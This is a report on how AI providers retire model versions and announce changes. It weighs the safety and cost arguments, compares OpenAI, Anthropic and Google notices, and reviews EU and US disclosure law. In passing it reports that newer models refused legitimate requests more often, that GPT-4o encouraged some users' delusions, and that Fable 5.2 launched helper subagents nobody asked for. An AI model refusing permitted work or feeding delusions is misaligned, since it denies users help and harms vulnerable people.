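
Empathy scores hardly differed between the older and newer models, but the newer ones were better at recognising danger. In a conversation with a child about self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. However, the newer models also gave advice more readily. When a user described panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

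This is decent evidence that safety improved in one respect and declined in another, but weaker evidence that users were wrong about warmth. The system prompt told every model to be warm, which may have hidden a difference in their normal manner, and the empathy scores were so close to the top of the scale that they left little room for a difference to appear. Keeman and Keeman also tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, while many of the protesters were comparing GPT-4o with full-size GPT-5 models. And someone can miss a familiar way of talking even if a judge rates the new one as equally kind. OpenAI acknowledged that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

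### The case for replacing old versions

The people who most need a safety fix may be the least likely to choose it. If a model encourages someone's delusions, that person may well prefer it to a successor that questions them. A provider can be sure of reaching these users only by replacing the model for everyone. Keeman and Keeman's results on crisis detection suggest that the benefit could be large for a child in trouble. A provider that keeps an old version available must also test it, monitor it and protect it against newly discovered jailbreaks.

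Old versions also take up scarce chips, even when few people use them, and those chips could give everyone else faster answers or higher limits. Chips work most efficiently when they process many requests together, so a model with few users costs much more per answer. Altman wrote in August 2025 that GPT-4.5 was restricted to the most expensive subscription because "it costs a lot of GPUs". In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT to serve its newer models better.

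Most users also get a better or cheaper model. Average accuracy rose in nearly all of Sheng and Lu's comparisons between successive models. Many people never change a default setting, so they benefit from progress only if the provider moves them to a newer model. Willison pointed out in 2025 that the old model menu had left many ChatGPT users on GPT-4o, unaware of a year of improvements. If only 0.1% of users still choose an old model each day, the other 99.9% are paying to keep it available for them.

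### The case for keeping old versions available

A provider that retires a version saves money on chips, while its customers pay for the migration, the new tests and any mistakes the new version makes. The provider will therefore probably retire versions earlier than it would if it bore those costs itself. In all 30 of Sheng and Lu's comparisons, some cases got worse, and a higher average score doesn't compensate the customers who have those cases.

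The safety argument also applies only to some uses, since a program that reads invoices can't encourage anyone's delusions. OpenAI evidently recognized this, because it removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts but kept selling older snapshots of it to developers for another eleven months. A provider can restrict a risky model to certain customers or purposes instead of withdrawing it from everyone. This safeguard is imperfect because someone can build a companion app on the API, and Willison expected some ChatGPT users to move to such apps.

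Some customers would pay the full cost of running an old version, even if it were several times the current price. A business might find that cheaper than validating a new model, and a user attached to the old version might accept slower replies. If a provider refuses to offer the old version at any price, the shortage of chips explains only part of the decision.

People can also lose evidence when a version is replaced. A researcher who doubts a published result, or a court deciding whether GPT-4o coached someone towards suicide, may need to see how the old version responds to the same messages. Saved conversations show what it wrote once, but not how often it would have written something similar.

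| Point of disagreement | Case for replacing | Case for keeping | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the new version is an adequate substitute | It is better for most people | It can be worse for a particular task or person | Good evidence for both |
| What an old version costs to keep | It takes chips from many users | Those who want it could pay | The providers' deprecation notices give no cost figures |
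| Whether attachment to a model is a harm | It can trap vulnerable people | It can comfort and support them | Serious individual cases on both sides, but no measure of the overall effect |
| Whether safety requires complete withdrawal | Optional fixes miss those at risk | Restricting access would be enough | OpenAI restricted access to GPT-4o first, but no study compares the results |
| Who should pay for the move | Customers accept updates when they buy a service | The provider chooses the date and should share the cost | A question of fairness more than fact |

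Providers could settle the disagreement about cost fairly easily by publishing how much it costs to serve a model with few users. For now, the case for fast replacement seems strongest for consumer chatbots with a known safety fault, although 15 days was too short for people who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support. The case is weakest for businesses whose use of an old model poses no particular danger and who are willing to pay for more time.

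### What people can do to keep a version

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term, so it could bring a model back for a court case, a study or paying customers. It acknowledges that retirement forces users to migrate and takes models away from researchers, and it lists risks to safety and to the models' welfare. But it only "hopes" to make past models publicly available again and gives no date. Until then, researchers who used a retired Claude model in a published study can't rerun the study with the same model.

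OpenAI may let developers reserve dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date "in some cases". Customers have to ask the sales team for details because OpenAI's deprecations page lists no prices, minimum purchase or eligible models. Dedicated capacity means paying for chips that serve one customer, so it could suit a large company that would otherwise have to revalidate a critical process. It does not help a university group with a small grant or someone with a $20 subscription. A business that might need it should get a written offer before relying on it, preferably before choosing the model.

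OpenAI also lets Enterprise and Edu customers turn on selected older models in ChatGPT for a limited period, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. In 2026, ordinary subscribers got 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5, both longer than they had for GPT-4o. People who miss a model's manner can use OpenAI's style and warmth settings to make a new model friendlier, but more than a quarter of the posts that gave a reason in Wu's study objected that no replacement was equivalent.

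Open weights give users the most control, because anyone who downloads a model can keep the same version indefinitely. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing the weights in a permanent archive alongside the paper. They cite studies in which open models matched closed ones at some medical tasks, such as extracting findings from radiology reports. Yet only about 12% of the mentions they counted were of open-weight models, perhaps because closed models are easier to start using and often more capable.

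Running an open model also takes work. The largest ones need a lot of expensive hardware, and whoever runs one must manage security and safety filters. Renting one from a hosting company is easier, but the host can withdraw it, as happened with `gemma3:12b`. Open models also help less once someone depends on a closed one. Someone attached to GPT-4o can't download it, and a business that validated a process on a closed model would have to validate it again on an open one.

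## Telling users what changed

Few people can keep an old model version for long, so most depend on the provider to explain how the new one differs. A useful notice answers six questions:

1. Has anything changed? A developer who doesn't know about an update will look for the fault in their own code.
2. When did it change? With a date, the developer can compare results from before and after.
3. Which layer changed? New weights call for a full regression test, but a new system prompt in the provider's app doesn't affect programs that use the API.
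4. Which behaviours changed? Even an improvement can break a program that relied on the old behaviour.
5. What got worse? Providers advertise the gains, so users are least likely to hear about the losses.
6. How can users go back, and for how long?

OpenAI answered most of these questions in its September 2026 note about the image-encoding bug. But it didn't say when the bug began, so customers couldn't tell which earlier results to distrust.

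### Three notices compared

#### OpenAI's `chat-latest`, 24 November

OpenAI's changelog entry for this update is four sentences long. The company announced that the alias now pointed to the latest model for ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, recommended GPT-6.2 for production and promised regular updates. The entry differs from the one for 7 October only in recommending GPT-6.2 instead of GPT-6.

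The fourth sentence links to more information. In the matching August entry, OpenAI linked to the alias's page, *Chat Latest*, which gives the price, size limits and supported features. In July, that page had no list of changes. OpenAI wrote there that snapshots let developers lock in a version, but the only snapshot it listed was `chat-latest` itself.

The model that reached ChatGPT's Chat tab that week was a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation, according to Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026). OpenAI published more about it in the system card, which Schock (2026) summarised in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*. The new model made things up much less often than GPT-6 Sol on questions where users had earlier reported factual errors, but the error rate was about the same on other factual questions and on hard medical,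 legal and financial ones. It also refused legitimate requests slightly more often and kept more closely to OpenAI's defaults, even when users were allowed to depart from them.

Schock's article is an AI-assisted, second-hand account, so its details are worth checking against the card before a developer relies on them. If the article is right, OpenAI disclosed two regressions but left them out of the changelog that developers using the alias would read.

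#### Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* is much more specific. Anthropic calls the move from Fable 5.1 "mostly drop-in", but lists four changes that can break existing code:

- The API is stricter about programs that edit earlier messages.
- Fable 5.1 can't read reasoning stored by Fable 5.2.
- Except on Amazon Bedrock, the API rejects the older version of the tool for controlling a computer.
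- A program that gives Fable 5.2 a second model as an adviser must choose Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 for that role.

Anthropic also lists changes in behaviour. In its tests at medium effort or above, a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning, though it usually works on Fable 5.1. A request with a low output limit may therefore run out of tokens before the answer begins. At high effort in a programming product, Fable 5.2 also started helper models (subagents) to review its work, which Fable 5.1 hadn't done on the same tasks. Fable 5.2's tokens cost 20% less, but a session that uses over 25% more of them will cost more.

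The guide has no release date and no test scores comparing the two versions. Developers can learn from it which code to fix, but not whether the model has become worse at, say, summarising contracts. Anthropic puts some of that information on other pages. For the previous update, it used a separate guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, to describe differences in writing style, search and mistaken safety blocks.

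Anthropic reported that update's safety regressions in the system card, including more frequent undesirable replies to single harmful requests. It found that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so developers who call the API without such instructions may see more of these replies than people who use the app.

#### Google's guides to Gemini 3.8 Flash

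Google acknowledges in its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, written for Google Cloud customers, that the model uses more tokens than 3.7 Flash. *Tính năng mới trong Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the Vietnamese edition of its guide for the Gemini API, explains that this is because the model takes smaller reasoning steps, calls tools repeatedly and checks its work on difficult tasks. Google also gives early notice that its introductory prices, $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, will double on 1 January 2027.

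The Google Cloud guide compares the two versions on seven benchmarks. Scores rose on six and fell from 45.7% to 45.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. That test has about 2,500 questions, so the drop is only seven or eight answers and could easily be chance. Still, Google published the lower score when it could have left it out.

In both guides, Google suggested that developers who wanted to use fewer tokens go back to 3.7 Flash, and in the Gemini API guide it described that model as fully supported. But 36 days after releasing 3.8 Flash, Google began redirecting Gemini API requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

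| Question | OpenAI, `chat-latest` entry | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 guide | Google, 3.8 Flash guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anything changed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When? | 24 November | No date | No date; 2 September in the release notes |
| Which layer? | "Snapshot", with no further detail | New model and new API rules | New model and new API rules |
| Which behaviours? | None given | Three, with a link to more | Longer reasoning, more tool calls and more checking |
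| What got worse? | Nothing listed | Compatibility with existing code | Token use, and one score slightly |
| How to go back? | No instructions | Use the old name, but lose stored reasoning | Use 3.7 Flash, which worked on the Gemini API until 8 October |

None of the three has a section on what the new version does worse, but OpenAI has written one before. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the entry for a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode lists known limitations. OpenAI warned that the update could slightly reduce audio quality, with unexpected changes in tone and pitch that were more noticeable in some voices.

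### Where providers announce changes

A user who wants the full account of an update may have to look in several places.

| Channel | Whom it reaches | What it mostly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Customers who use a retiring model | Retirement dates and replacements |
| API changelog | Developers who check it | New models, new settings and some faults |
| Migration guide | Developers who already plan to switch | Changes to code, cost and behaviour |
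| System card | Mainly researchers, journalists and safety specialists | Safety tests, including some regressions |
| Chat release notes | App users who look for them | Features, tone and default models |
| Status page | People who already suspect a fault | Outages and some quality problems |
| Machine-readable fields | Programs written to check them | Model names and shutdown dates |

Email is the only one of these that reaches people who aren't looking for news. On their deprecations pages, OpenAI and Anthropic promise an email when they retire a model, but not when a model's behaviour changes.

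Two channels can describe the same update quite differently. On 7 October, a developer reading OpenAI's API changelog learned only that `chat-latest` had moved. The entry for that day in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explains that paying customers were getting GPT-6 Sol, that free users would get the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and that GPT-6 could begin an answer before it had finished reasoning. But the release notes contain too much news. OpenAI added sixteen entries on 29 September, and only one announced a new model.

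Business customers have another list to follow, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). OpenAI also publishes a combined list, titled *Nota Keluaran* (2026) in its Malay edition, that labels each entry "API" or "ChatGPT". The combined list is more convenient, but it still mixes model updates with payment features and account settings.

The *Model Release Notes* often make it clearer which layer changed. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI titled an entry "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", so readers could see that it had changed the instructions given to the model. Two weeks later, it disclosed that on 10 January it had shortened the Standard and Light reasoning times for GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened Extended too. It restored Extended on 4 February. People who had chosen Extended for hard questions got less reasoning for 25 days, and the notes contain no earlier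 entry about the change.

### Finding out which model answered

Programs can read some version information directly. OpenAI includes a `shutdown_date` field in both its full list of models and the record for a single model, so a short daily script can check every model an application uses and alert the team when a date appears or changes. In January 2026, Google added a similar feature that gives the lifecycle stage and deprecation timeline of some models. These fields cover only retirement, so a script that watched `shutdown_date` would not have alerted the team when OpenAI moved `chat-latest` in November.

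The model name returned with each reply can show that an alias now points to a different model, as in DeepSeek's sample code. A developer who logs this name can set an alert for when it changes. This works less well if the provider gives successive models the same name, as OpenAI appears to do for `chat-latest`, based on its July page.

Developers also can't tell from a model's name whether the serving stack has changed. In November 2023, OpenAI introduced a second field, `system_fingerprint`, to help developers notice changes to the configuration behind a model. A different fingerprint shows that something has changed, but developers still have to find out what.

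Providers differ in whether their replies identify the model that answered a rerouted request. Gemini API replies include a `modelVersion` field, but Google's release note about rerouting 3.7 Flash doesn't specify whether the field gives the name the program requested or the model that answered. A developer can find out by sending one request to the old model name.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent organisations testing Claude Fable 5 couldn't readily tell whether it or the weaker Opus 4.8 had answered. Fable 5 refused some test prompts, and others were rerouted to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100%. A score published for Fable 5 from such a test could largely reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

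Anthropic's API for Fable 5.2 helps developers track what changed. When a safety filter declines a request, the developer receives a refusal with a category and can choose whether to have another model try the request. If the API drops stored reasoning after a model switch, developers who have turned on a beta option receive a list of what was dropped and why.

People who use chat apps get less information about model changes. In October 2025, when OpenAI was sending sensitive parts of conversations to a different model, it promised that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", which helps only those who already suspect a switch. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying customers who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, although the smaller model didn't appear in the menu.

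### How notices could improve

One proposal is to make version numbers more informative. Many programmers use semantic versioning, a convention with three numbers, as in 2.4.1. The first number rises when a change can break existing code, the second for compatible new features and the third for compatible fixes. Under this rule, Fable 5.2 would have needed a new first number. So would Fable 5.1, because the API stopped letting developers force the model to call a tool. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes that update as "mostly drop-in", which is true for most programs but not for those that forced tool calls.

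Semantic versioning works less well for a model's behaviour than for its API. Any change to the weights may break someone's prompt, so nearly every release would need a new major version number. A provider could use semantic versioning for its API rules, which it can check precisely, and identify the weights with a separate date or code.

Providers could also publish regression results. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2018) proposed that each card explain how a version differs from earlier ones, and a count of flips, meaning answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, would do this compactly. Google, for example, could publish the number of flips in each direction on Humanity's Last Exam without releasing the test questions.

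A public register would list every change in one place, with its date, the endpoint affected and the layer that changed. Together's changelog already does part of this, and it confirmed one of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues had detected.

Providers can tell users about the changes they have measured, even though the main objection to doing so, that nobody can list every change in a model's behaviour, is correct. People can send a model an unlimited variety of prompts, and providers have missed serious faults in their own tests. In August 2024, OpenAI gave developers access to a new version of GPT-4o under an alias, and Tarantola, a technology journalist, complained that the published size limits and knowledge cutoff gave no insight into what the model could do. OpenAI's explanation was that measuring and describing such changes was itself a research problem. By November 2026, however,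 OpenAI had apparently measured the rise in unnecessary refusals and recorded it in the system card, so it could have reported the rise in the changelog in one sentence.

Detailed notices could also help attackers, for example if a provider explained exactly how it had changed a safety filter. Providers can avoid this by describing the effect of a change but not the method. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. OpenAI warned that the safeguards could hinder harmless users, and let people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

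Users may ignore notices that are too frequent or too long, so the first version should be short. For the November update, this would have been enough if Schock's summary is accurate:

> On 24 November, `chat-latest` moved to a chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol. It makes fewer factual errors than the October model on the kinds of questions users had reported, and about as many on others. It refuses legitimate requests slightly more often and follows our default style more closely. You cannot return to the October model, but `gpt-6.2-sol` is available if you need a fixed version.

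Companies have a commercial reason not to list regressions, because competitors can use the list in their advertising. A company that lists none may also look better than it is. Providers would have less reason to withhold regressions if the law required all of them to report in the same format.

### What the law requires

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York deal mostly with documentation and severe risks. A provider can comply with them without telling users which everyday behaviours have changed.

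The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, including the chat models described here, since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must do more, for example assess risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

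The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a large pre-training run and any later development by the same provider as one model. A minor version made by further post-training is therefore usually an update to an existing model, and the provider has to revise the model's documents. A different company that modifies the model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is high compared with all of DeepSeek's extra pre-training on the V3 base in 2025, which used about an eighth as many tokens as the original run.

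OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which adds detail to these duties. Signatories promise to update their documentation for new versions of a model and to keep the old documentation for ten years. If they deliberately change a model in a way that undermines their case for its safety, they must redo the risk assessment before releasing the change. Much of this material goes to regulators or to companies that build on the model. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't require it.

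California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The report covers details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report doesn't have to compare the model with its predecessor.

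SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It leaves the largest developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether an update qualifies. A typical update that changes only tone or formatting probably doesn't. Fable 5.1 is a stronger candidate, because Anthropic found the underlying model better at cybersecurity and raised its own estimate of catastrophic alignment risk.

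The largest companies often publish a suitable document without settling the question. A system card satisfies SB 53 if it contains the required information, and Anthropic issues one with every model release. OpenAI published a safety report, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, when it changed ChatGPT's model but kept the GPT-5.6 name. The report included the company's first dedicated tests of how its models treat users under 18.

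New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including the report for new and substantially modified models, so it will raise the same uncertainty about minor versions. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Those reports go to the state, and users would not learn from them that their chatbot has become more likely to refuse requests.

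European consumer law may give subscribers more protection. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, a company must clearly tell consumers when it changes a digital service for any reason other than keeping it as agreed. If the change makes the service worse for a consumer in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can generally cancel free of charge within 30 days. It isn't clear how courts would apply this to a new language model. A subscriber would probably have to show that the new version was worse for their own use, which is hard to do once the old one is gone.
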